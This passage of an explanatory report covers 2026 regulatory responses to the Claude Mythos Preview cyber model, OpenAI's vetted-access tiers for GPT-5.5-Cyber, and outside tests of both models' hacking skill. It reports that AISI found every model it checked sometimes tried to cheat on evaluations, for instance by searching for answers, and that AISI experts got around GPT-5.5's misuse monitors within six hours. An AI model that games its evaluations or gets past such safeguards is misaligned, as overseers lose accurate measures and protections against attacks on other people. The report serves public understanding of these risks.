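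### The Treasury's roundtables

American supervisors discussed the matter more openly on 27 April, at a Treasury roundtable with banks, insurers, technology companies and regulators. It was the third in a series on AI in finance that the Treasury organised with the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of federal regulators.

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, gave the main speech. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026), she confirmed that Bessent and Powell had brought the largest banks together to discuss Mythos. She called such discussions "extremely beneficial" and said that banks of all sizes were worried about access to the model.

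Bowman described Mythos as useful to defenders and dangerous in the wrong hands, but she did not ask banks to do anything new. Most of her speech was about making it easier for them to use AI. Ten days earlier, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators had said that their guidance on the risks of banks' mathematical models did not cover generative AI, which produces text or code. The Federal Reserve was also shifting its supervision towards material financial risks, which can make a bank fail. Slow patching does not obviously count as such a risk, although by the IMF's reasoning it should.

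The US Treasury's *AI Innovation Series* (2026) readout of the day does not mention Mythos. It says participants wanted AI tools to defend against AI-assisted attacks and asked agencies for consistent incident-reporting rules that would not punish those who report promptly. Some firms complained that suppliers adopt AI without telling them. Others wanted cross-industry groups to share data on AI-related cyber risks. Participants described the cyber insurance market as growing but still small, so firms could not rely much on insurance.

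A fourth roundtable on 19 May dealt mostly with growth, jobs and competition between countries. Participants said they were unsure how regulators would treat AI tools used for cybersecurity, according to the US Treasury. They also suggested that companies and government work together on smaller institutions' access to AI. Six weeks after the meeting with the bank chiefs, these public discussions had still produced no specific instructions on patching.

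### What foreign supervisors asked of banks

Canada's finance ministry, central bank and bank executives met on 10 April, and a ministry spokesperson told Reuters that they had discussed Anthropic's model. On 29 April the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) emailed a warning that named Claude Mythos to the heads of technology, security and risk at the banks and insurers it supervises. The Next Web's *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* noted that it was unusual for a regulator to name a product.

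OSFI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the most practical advice of the early warnings. OSFI thought institutions that scan for flaws periodically and patch on a fixed schedule might suffer attacks at nearly the same time. It suggested that they test and install patches faster, keep an up-to-date list of their equipment, and use logins that a fake website cannot steal. A bank that could not patch at once could divide its network so that an intruder in one section could not easily reach the others. OSFI recognised that frequent patching can cause outages, and recommended tested backups. These were all measures to consider under existing guidelines, and OSFI set no new rules or deadlines.

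In Britain, Bailey said on 14 April that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world" open, and that regulators had to understand the implications quickly (Reuters, *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model*, 2026). On 22 April, an industry group that the Bank of England chairs jointly with the trade body UK Finance declared the sector "prepared" (Bloomberg, *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says*, 2026). The group included the banks whose readiness it was judging, so its verdict deserves little weight. *BoE Pushes Banks To Combat Anthropic Mythos-Type AI Risk* (Davidson, 2026) reported on 23 April that the Bank and UK Finance were urging banks and insurers to strengthen their defences with AI.

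The British authorities sounded less relaxed on 15 May, when the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank and the finance ministry said in a joint statement that the best current models could already do more than a skilled human attacker, faster and more cheaply. They said boards should understand the risk and spend accordingly, particularly where a bank still used systems that their makers no longer supported. Banks should also be able to rank and repair many flaws quickly, keep track of open-source software in their systems, and recover fast from disruption. They said none of this was a new requirement.

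By July, Bailey was asking whether the existing standard was high enough. The Bank was considering whether the most important services should have a way to rebuild their systems from scratch on isolated machines, or a stand-in facility that could provide a minimum service during an outage. Either option would be expensive, but would address the systemic problem better than faster patching because it would still help after a successful attack.

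The ECB asked the most of banks. In his interview, published on 13 May, Elderson told them to look for flaws with whatever AI tools they had, since lack of access to Mythos was "not an excuse for inaction". He wanted them to fix even minor flaws right away, because the model could combine several into a serious attack. Taken literally, this would be very hard, because a bank that treats every flaw as urgent has no way to decide which patch to test first. Rushing more patches would also cause more of the outages that worried OSFI and Bailey.

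The ECB's later instructions were more workable than the April warnings, which gave supervisors nothing to check. On 7 July, the chair of its supervisory board wrote to the heads of the euro area's largest banks, telling them to protect systems exposed to the internet first (Buch 2026, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*). Each bank had to submit an action plan by 31 October covering faster patching, better monitoring, suppliers and the replacement of outdated technology, with resources, responsibilities and dates. To free up staff, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027.

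In April, the IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, warned that the international monetary system was unprepared for AI-driven cyber risks, according to the OECD's *IMF Warns of AI-Driven Cybersecurity Risks to Global Financial System* (2026). The IMF cannot give banks orders, so in a May article it called on government authorities to run cyber stress tests, make banks limit how far an intruder can spread, and share information across borders. It was especially worried about poorer countries, where attackers may find weaker defences.

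Bailey chairs the Financial Stability Board, through which the main economies' financial authorities coordinate their work. At his request, Anthropic agreed to brief the board's members (CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026)). He later wrote to G20 finance ministers that advanced AI was "the most immediate concern" for financial stability, according to CIR Magazine's *Bailey warns G20 over AI cyber risk to markets*.

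### Hospitals, power and other sectors

Most of the technical argument applies beyond banking. Hospitals and power companies also run old equipment, share suppliers and struggle to take systems offline for repairs. Steven Swift, who runs the security company Suzu Labs, told CPO Magazine that there was "not much here that's unique to the banking sector". *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), a 15 April memo from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell to its clients, treated the model as a risk for all companies and told them to expect a wave of urgent patches from Project Glasswing. The firm said its advice on patching, suppliers and access was not new.

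Yet the public alarm centred on finance. Shah called the 7 April meeting the first documented case of its kind, and expected energy, healthcare and transport to face the same problem later. Financial authorities mentioned other sectors mostly because banks depend on them. Elderson told banks to plan for attacks on other infrastructure they rely on, and Bailey named energy and telecoms. The IMF noted that an attack could spread between finance, energy, telecoms and public services because they share digital platforms (Roland, 2026, *IMF says Anthropic’s Mythos AI model poses cyber threats*).

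This imbalance probably reflected how governments supervise banks more than where an attack would do the most harm. A handful of banks hold a large share of American deposits, and two officials could get most of their chiefs into one room in a day. But the United States has about 6,000 hospitals and thousands of electric and water utilities, many of them small and locally run. Bank supervisors also have inspectors, legal powers and long experience with crises that spread from one institution to the next.

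The published evidence was also weaker for power and water. Mythos Preview had failed on the simulated industrial control system in Anthropic's outside tests. That is only partly reassuring, because an attacker may not need to reach the machinery. In 2021 criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, and the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution.

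Hospitals had already been through the kind of shared failure that bank regulators feared. In 2024 an attack on Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims, delayed payments to hospitals and pharmacies across the United States. A computer outage at a hospital can also harm patients within hours, while a bank can often correct a late payment afterwards.

Even so, the concern that reached the White House came largely from the banks. Binkley and O'Brien, reporting for the Associated Press, traced the push for government vetting of powerful models to growing worry in "the banking industry and other institutions". After the Treasury meeting, they wrote, some of Trump's allies began to propose better ways to get the models to trusted security experts.

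## May 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and its tiers of access

On 7 May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI began offering GPT-5.5-Cyber to security workers who protect critical infrastructure. It was a less restricted version of GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model that OpenAI had put on sale to the public on 23 April. A middle tier gave vetted users GPT-5.5 itself with looser limits than the public had.

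OpenAI's scheme for vetting these users, Trusted Access for Cyber, was older than Mythos Preview. OpenAI announced it as a trial on 5 February in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Defenders and attackers often ask a model for the same thing, so limits strict enough to stop attackers also hinder defenders. OpenAI decided to check who was asking and loosen the limits for people it trusted. On 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said it would expand the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a forerunner of GPT-5.5-Cyber.

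### What each level allowed

Anyone with a paid ChatGPT subscription could use ordinary GPT-5.5 without going through the Trusted Access checks. From 24 April, software developers could also build it into their own products. It would review code for weaknesses, write patches and help work out how someone might attack a system.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests, such as help with stealing passwords, and added two automatic monitors. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a fast monitor first checks whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower one classifies the help the model is giving and blocks the dangerous kinds. For ordinary users, the blocked kinds included exploits that combine several flaws and large automated searches for flaws, both of which defenders also want. OpenAI could also restrict or ban an account that kept setting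 off the monitors. It admitted in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) that "some users may find" the stricter monitoring "annoying initially".

GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber was the same model with looser monitoring. Individuals had to prove their identity, which in April meant sending a photo of a government ID to an identity-verification company called Persona, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Organisations had to explain what security work they did and how they would use the model. OpenAI did not approve everyone who applied.

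Approved users could have the model confirm and rank flaws, study malicious software, take apart programs without their source code, and check that a patch worked. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* reported that it would also write a working exploit for a published flaw. A defender can use an exploit to test a patch, but a criminal could use it in an attack, so OpenAI was already placing considerable trust in these users.

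Customers needed a separate approval to use GPT-5.5-Cyber and could not simply buy it. OpenAI meant the model for penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission, and for red teaming, a broader exercise in which they imitate a real intruder. In practice, the main addition was that the model would test exploits on live systems as well as write them.

A stolen login would give a thief the same freedom, so OpenAI tightened its account rules. From 1 June, individuals using its most permissive models had to turn on the protections described in OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026). They had to sign in with a physical security key or a passkey, a device-stored login that a fake website cannot capture. Passwords no longer worked, and nobody could recover the account by email or text message. Organisations could instead confirm that their staff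 logins resisted phishing.

Even vetted users could not get help with stealing passwords, hiding inside a network, spreading malicious software or attacking other people's systems. The ban on attacking other people's systems is the hardest to enforce, because it is hard to tell from monitoring a conversation who owns the computer under attack. OpenAI therefore relied partly on contracts to enforce it. Organisations agree to be responsible for everything done with their logins and to cover OpenAI's costs if misuse leads to claims by others. OpenAI can cut them off without a refund.

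Organisations could use Trusted Access only for internal security work and could not resell it or build it into products for customers. This mattered to small banks, which often rely on outside suppliers for their technology. A supplier could use the model to check its own software, but could not share its access with the banks it served. On 22 June OpenAI relaxed the rule for selected security companies, which could then use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access in their products.

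### More permissive, but not much more capable

OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), that the first preview was "not intended to significantly increase cyber capability beyond GPT‑5.5". The company had trained the preview mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to beat GPT‑5.5 on every test.

The Decoder reported this, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows* quoted the sentence in full. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) left it out, but cited an unnamed source who thought GPT-5.5-Cyber was roughly on par with Mythos. Later that month, Axios' *Scoop*, on Trump's draft order, named Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as the models that had raised alarm inside and outside government because they could find and exploit flaws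 with "unprecedented speed".

If OpenAI's description is right, most of that speed came from GPT-5.5, which had been on sale to the public for two weeks before GPT-5.5-Cyber appeared. Cancelling GPT-5.5-Cyber would have left the same ability on sale, subject to OpenAI's monitoring. The new version was less likely to refuse requests to use that ability. This is a real danger, because a capable model that refuses to attack anything is of little use to a criminal. But the danger comes from a limited number of vetted accounts, if OpenAI approves the wrong person or somebody steals a login.

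The worry with ordinary GPT-5.5 is whether its safeguards hold. Before the launch, experts at Britain's AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a way around them that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had given them to try. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from confirming that the final version was any better. OpenAI reported that the final version blocked every serious bypass its other outside testers had found. A well-organised criminal group could manage six hours of expert work, although OpenAI might notice and ban an account that kept trying. Ordinary GPT-5.5, which is on general sale, may therefore have deserved more of the alarm than GPT-5.5-Cyber.

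OpenAI considered GPT-5.5 safe to sell because it rated the model's cyber abilities "High" but short of "Critical", a level that would include writing working exploits for zero-days in many well-defended systems without human help. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5 searched heavily protected software for days at a time and found promising flaws, but never turned one into a complete working attack. Mythos Preview had improved most on its predecessors in exploit writing, so the two models may have differed on the skill that mattered most, even though outside testers found them close overall.

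The statement that GPT-5.5-Cyber was no great advance was accurate for about six weeks. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), published on 22 June, introduced a full version and called the May one an "initial permissive-only preview". The new version was more capable as well as less likely to refuse. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits, it succeeded on 39.5% of tasks, compared with 26% for GPT-5.5. After that, there was reason to worry about GPT-5.5-Cyber's capabilities as well as who had access to it.

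### OpenAI's policy and Anthropic's

Both companies reserved their least restricted models for approved security workers, and differed mainly in what they offered everyone else. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview to around fifty organisations and kept it from the public, which had weaker models such as Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI sold the public nearly the same ability that its vetted users had, with monitors to restrict its use. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.5 reproduced 82% of the known flaws in the CyberGym test, and Opus 4.7 73%.

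OpenAI made its case most fully in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). It wanted clear criteria, such as proof of identity, that software could increasingly apply instead of case-by-case decisions, because it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". This approach is attractive to banks because any of them could buy GPT-5.5 and apply for looser limits, whereas Anthropic had named one bank among its launch partners. A hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software could also apply to OpenAI.

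OpenAI's practice was less open than this suggests. It also weighed each applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", a subjective criterion that probably favours large security companies. Identity checks have limited value because they don't show what people intend to do. Thousands of users are also much harder to monitor than fifty.

Anthropic argued that it did not yet have safeguards reliable enough for a public release. The British institute's success against GPT-5.5 supports that caution, since the safeguards on a publicly sold model have to withstand anyone who tries to break them. But a private company decided which organisations could join the programme, and those outside it could not use the model directly. Limiting access to a small group also carried risk. Anthropic monitored its partners' work without blocking it, so a dishonest employee at one of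 them might have been able to do more harm than a dishonest user of GPT-5.5-Cyber.

The choice between the two policies depends heavily on how soon other developers catch up. If they need a year, withholding a model gives defenders that year to find and repair flaws before most attackers have a similar one. If they need only a few weeks, withholding it leaves many defenders without a tool that attackers will soon have anyway.

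OpenAI has since tightened access at the top of its scheme. In August it divided Trusted Access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and introduced a successor model, GPT-5.6-Cyber (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Individuals can apply only for Blue, which excludes the specialised cyber models, and they now need a physical security key. OpenAI offers GPT-5.5-Cyber only to customers who already had it, and will withdraw it from its developer service on 1 February 2027.

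### Why one company's restraint was not enough

GPT-5.5 went on sale sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI must already have been close by then, because sixteen days is too short to develop such a model from scratch, though Help Net Security called GPT-5.5 OpenAI's answer to Mythos. Anthropic had expected others to catch up before long, but it could not know how soon and had no say in what they would do with their models.

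Sixteen days is about as long as a careful bank might spend testing a single patch. Most of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched when OpenAI began selling a model that was similarly good at finding flaws. OpenAI's model would not necessarily find the same ones, but nobody could count on it missing them.

After that, keeping Mythos Preview from the public protected people only as far as OpenAI's safeguards worked. That protection would also depend on the next developer to catch up, who might not use any safeguards. Competition makes this worse, because a company that withholds a model loses sales to competitors that release theirs, and may be less willing to withhold the next one.

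OpenAI had predicted in February that many models with strong cyber skills would soon be available, including open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer of such a model cannot check who is using it or close their account, and users can retrain it to stop refusing requests. Neither company's policy could address that except by helping defenders prepare.

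Anthropic's restraint still had some value. Its partners used the time to find and report flaws, and attackers who wanted to misuse GPT-5.5 first had to get past OpenAI's monitors. But the head start shrank as soon as OpenAI decided, under its own rules, that its model was safe to sell. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, had examined GPT-5.5 before its release but had no power to delay it. A longer head start would have required an arrangement that covered several developers. On the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber, Axios reported that the White House was discussing executive actions that could change the government's role in future releases.

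## April to June 2026: outside tests of the models and the dispute over the results

The April warnings to banks were based largely on what Anthropic had published about its own model, Claude Mythos Preview. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had early access to the model, published its own results in April and May. In June the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence. The lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, and the founder of a rival security company argued that Anthropic's claims were overblown. Few people disputed that Mythos Preview wrote exploits better than earlier models. The argument was mostly about whether it was also much better at finding flaws.

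### The British tests

AISI has tested AI models' hacking skills since 2023. One of its two main methods is the capture-the-flag task, in which a model has to break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. The easiest tasks suit a technically minded beginner, and the hardest usually take a specialist with at least ten years' experience. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert task before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

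That percentage probably rests on few tasks. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the whole set at 96 tasks and used 70 for a comparison, only eight of which were at expert level. Even if the other 26 were all at that level, the set would have only 34 expert tasks. AISI gave Mythos Preview five attempts at each task, but repeating a task reveals little about how a model would do on a different one.

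A capture-the-flag task also covers only one or two skills. To test whether a model could carry out a whole attack, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to steal data from a protected database. The attack takes 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

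In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress near that limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

Such an attack would be fairly cheap. AISI later put the cost of a full attempt with Opus 4.6 at about $85. Mythos Preview costs about five times as much per token, which suggests roughly $425 per attempt. If three in ten attempts succeed, a completed attack would cost about $1,400, or $70 for each hour of expert work it replaced.

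The April version failed on AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial site. The model got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the failure revealed little about whether it could attack industrial controls.

AISI then received a newer version of the model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI was already selling to the public, completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. Anthropic had also given the newer version of its model to its partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

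Both networks were easier targets than a bank's. Nobody was defending them, they lacked common security software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms that would alert a bank's security staff. The models also started with access to the network, so the tests did not measure whether they could break in. The designers had made sure that there was a route to the goal, which a real network may not have.

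AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* also pointed out this uncertainty. Six successes in ten is therefore a poor guide to the chance of a successful attack on a large bank, although some of the small suppliers that banks depend on may more closely resemble the test network.

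Models can also inflate their scores by breaking a test's rules, for instance by searching the internet for the answer. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked for cheating sometimes attempted it. AISI's staff read its test records by hand and, as far as they know, no successful cheating has affected the published results.

### What ten attempts can show

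Ten attempts are few enough that chance could explain the difference between three successes and six. An exact 95% interval gives the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. For three successes in ten, it runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were below 7%, three or more successes would occur less than 2.5% of the time, and if it were above 65%, three or fewer would be just as rare. For six successes, the interval runs from 26% to 88%. The two ranges overlap from 26% to 65%, so both versions of Mythos Preview could have had the same true rate, such as 45%.

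Comparing the two versions directly is more informative than checking whether their intervals overlap, because overlapping intervals do not prove that the versions were equal. Together they succeeded in nine of twenty attempts, split six and three. If they were equally good, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 37% of the time. AISI would have needed around 40 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%.

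The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, so the evidence for a real improvement is stronger than this calculation alone indicates. Similarly, ten attempts each are too few to show that GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview were equally capable, as some people concluded when both succeeded three times. One could have been several times as reliable as the other.

AISI also tracks progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It estimates how long each capture-the-flag task would take a human expert, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier and smaller model, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length for the best models was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months,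 which means nearly sixfold growth a year.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than even the faster trend predicted, but AISI could not measure by how much. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, even though AISI limited both to 2.5 million tokens per task. Because the models nearly always solved these tasks, AISI could not tell how much harder a task they could manage. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. It did not know whether the two models' results were the start of a faster trend or a single jump.

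### Epoch AI's review of exploit writing

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published on 11 June, relied less on any single test because it combined about fifteen, including AISI's, into one scale. Epoch then fitted a straight line to the trend since early 2025 and calculated how far ahead of it each new model was.

Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The trend would not have reached its score until around November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. These intervals overlap too, but Epoch measured both models against the same trend line, so an error in the line would shift both estimates in the same direction. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits.

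Epoch gave two explanations for why others had thought the models were about equal. Some early comparisons used a preliminary version of Mythos Preview that really was close to GPT-5.5. Others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. On CyberGym, for example, the companies' own figures for the two models were one percentage point apart. Epoch thought CyberGym had almost no room left to measure improvement, partly because about 5% of its flaws have descriptions too vague to work from.

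Two newer and harder tests separated the models better. *ExploitBench* (2026) uses 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and scores how close a model gets to full control of that part. Mythos Preview gained full control with 18 of the 41, well ahead of the models on public sale. *ExploitGym* (2026) uses 898 real flaws in browsers, Linux and ordinary programs. Its creators told Epoch that only 60% to 70% of these could lead to the kind of control that counts as a success, so Epoch treated 65% as the maximum score. Epoch's results barely changed with any maximum of 50% or more.

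Anthropic supported the development of both tests, which makes them less independent than AISI's. There is still good evidence for a jump in exploit writing, though the size of the jump is uncertain. AISI's tests on simulated networks and Anthropic's own comparisons also support it, and even the low end of Epoch's interval is three months ahead of trend.

### Whether the model was better at finding flaws

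Epoch's index mostly measures how well models write exploits. In some of its tests the model also has to find the weakness first, but a combined score does not separate the two skills. Epoch knew of no public test for finding flaws in source code on which the best models still had much room to improve, so it used the number of high-severity and critical CVEs from 21 large organisations instead. That number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

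The timing fits Mythos Preview, but the number of flaws people find depends on both how hard they search and how good their tools are. A company that runs four times as many searches with the same tool may find up to four times as many flaws. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits, and OpenAI was also paying for searches. Epoch therefore called the practical gain in discovery unclear. A fair comparison would give an old model and a new one the same budget to search the same code.

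The best-known figure, more than ten thousand high-severity or critical flaws, comes from Anthropic's first update on Project Glasswing, published on 22 May. Most of the roughly 50 partners had found hundreds each, and several told Anthropic they were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the internet's traffic, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers did.

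The total is less certain than it looks. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's security testing for the project, described the partners' findings as "estimated" high-severity and critical flaws, The Decoder reported. When people checked open-source flaws that the model had rated serious, they confirmed that rating for only 62%. The share may be higher for the partners' flaws, since the companies know their own software, but nobody has published a similar check. Anthropic also gave the partners free credits, so they were not neutral judges.

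The most useful comparison came from Mozilla, which fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla's developers accepted and repaired these flaws, so they were not false alarms, and Mythos Preview found them after Opus 4.6 had already found some of the easy ones. However, Anthropic's update did not compare the cost of the two searches. If Mozilla had ten times the budget for the second, that could explain much of the difference.

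Other partners' reports are harder to interpret. Palo Alto Networks said that leading models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but it was also using OpenAI's models. At an unnamed partner bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email and made fake phone calls. That case did not involve finding software flaws.

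XBOW, a company that sells automated attack testing, came closest to comparing the models at equal cost. A team of ten experts found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both could read the program's source code. Its advantage over GPT-5.5 was smaller. XBOW's chart shows about 11 successes for every miss with Mythos Preview and about 7.5 with GPT-5.5, or roughly 92% and 88% of the flaws. When given more time, GPT-5.5 often matched or beat Mythos Preview for less money. XBOW also found Mythos Preview weaker at tasks that needed judgment, such as deciding whether a command was safe to run.

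Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview mainly improved on them by raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws mattered. Fewer false alarms could save a security team a lot of time. The second improvement is harder to accept because the model overrated the severity of so many open-source flaws, although earlier models may have been worse.

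Developers were patching flaws more slowly than AI models were finding them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws in open-source software to developers, who had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average, and some developers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The backlog was partly due to many of the reports being recent, but Anthropic acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system.

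### The objection from curl

Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development, had agreed to let Anthropic's model examine the program. After delays in getting access himself, he accepted someone else's offer to run the search, and he received the report on 6 May. He described the result and what followed in *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) and an earlier post on the same blog.

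The model had examined 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours, curl's security team accepted one, which was of low severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the fifth was a bug with no effect on security. The report also listed about twenty other bugs, nearly all of them real. Stenberg decided the hype around the model had been "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found flaws better than the AI tools he had already used.

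The main reply to his objection is that those tools must have left few easy flaws to find. In the previous eight to ten months, products from Aisle, Zeropath and OpenAI had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl, probably including fixes for a dozen or more vulnerabilities. This may also explain the poor accuracy of the five main findings, because the fewer real flaws a program contains, the larger the share of false alarms among the suspected ones. Stenberg himself noted that the earlier tools had an easier job, and that the model might do better on other software.

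But the search with Mythos Preview had missed flaws in curl that other people found within weeks. By late May the project had confirmed a record twelve vulnerabilities for its next release, probably including the one from Mythos Preview. Outside researchers were sending in more than one report a day, and Stenberg said they now used AI extensively.

This is evidence against the idea that one search with Mythos Preview would find nearly everything in a program. It is weaker evidence that the model was no better than others, because one search is a small effort compared with the work of many researchers using different tools. Anthropic had run its model about a thousand times on OpenBSD to find the 27-year-old flaw. A better test would have repeated the curl search many times with each of two models, Mythos Preview and an older one.

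Stenberg was sceptical about Anthropic's model, but he thought the danger was real. He believed that all modern AI models were good at finding flaws, and that developers who did not use them were leaving those flaws for attackers to find. All the curl vulnerabilities of the past few years had been of low or medium severity, but handling the reports took up nearly all his working time.

### The objection from Aisle

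Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company Aisle, reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that he had given some of Anthropic's published examples to eight small, cheap models, most of which anyone can download. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw that had allowed a stranger to take control of a file server. The smallest cost 11 cents per million tokens. One model fully explained the subtler OpenBSD flaw, and another partly explained it.

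Fort concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model. A good system picks out suspicious code, checks the model's answers and discards false alarms. It can run a cheap model on all the code, while an expensive model has to be used more selectively. If he was right, withholding Mythos Preview did little to stop skilled attackers from finding flaws.

He acknowledged that his test left out much of the difficulty. He gave the models the flawed section of code with background information, and sometimes a hint about what to look for, whereas a real search begins with a whole program. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* made this criticism, but noted that Aisle had later built a system that narrowed the search and found the FreeBSD flaw again with cheap models.

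A reader then tried one of the models on the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. Fort ran the same check on seven models, most of them three times, and published the results. The models wrongly called the repaired code vulnerable in 13 of 19 attempts, and only one was right every time. A model that calls all code vulnerable will flag every real flaw, so the perfect score on the original code was weaker evidence of the models' ability than it had seemed.

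False alarms matter even more in a full search. Suppose one section of code in a thousand contains a flaw, and a model catches every flaw but also flags 5% of the sound sections. It would raise about 50 false alarms for every real flaw. Fort answered that the surrounding system has to remove the false alarms. That is reasonable, but it means the cheap model is only part of what a defender or attacker needs.

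David and Gervais (2026), two researchers at University College London, made the test harder in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*. They gave three models the whole file containing a flaw, up to about 4,500 lines, with no hint about what the flaw was. Each model got three attempts at each of six flaws that the researchers had linked to Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 found the right flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, Claude in one and the Chinese model Kimi K2 in none. Most often, the models went wrong by settling early on another suspicious piece of code in the same file.

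Both studies tested Kimi K2. It recognised the FreeBSD flaw when Fort gave it the relevant section, but missed it in all three attempts with the complete files. Finding the right place to look was evidently a large part of the problem, even within a file.

The London study also has weaknesses. David and Gervais call their Claude model Opus 4.7, but the version number they give belongs to Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, so the result probably understates what a current Claude model could do. Each attempt also had a small budget, and they did not test Mythos Preview under the same conditions. They argued that the public evidence could not separate the skill of the model from the size and design of the search, but did not claim to have refuted Anthropic.

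*Code-Augur* (2026) describes a later experiment in which a more elaborate search system succeeded with a cheap model, the downloadable DeepSeek V4 Pro. The system found a flaw in wolfSSL, a widely used encryption library, that Mythos Preview had found first. The search took two and a quarter hours and cost $1.39. This supports Fort, though it is a single success on a flaw that researchers already knew was there.

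In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort moved from repeating old discoveries to comparing public credits for new ones. Aisle and Anthropic were each credited with three CVEs in FreeBSD. In the April release of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic, Aisle was credited with five and Anthropic with one, which Aisle had reported 63 days earlier. In a reply on the LessWrong version of the critical essay, Fort complained that critics were confusing his small experiments with his company's record.

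The record is better evidence than the experiments, since the developers of FreeBSD and OpenSSL had accepted these flaws as real. But the numbers are small, and Fort had a commercial interest in the comparison. Most of Anthropic's findings were still secret, and nobody has published how much either company spent searching each program. The credits show that a specialist company could compete with Anthropic at finding flaws in well-tested software, but not that an attacker without such expertise could. Fort did not claim that Aisle matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

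### Results from newer models

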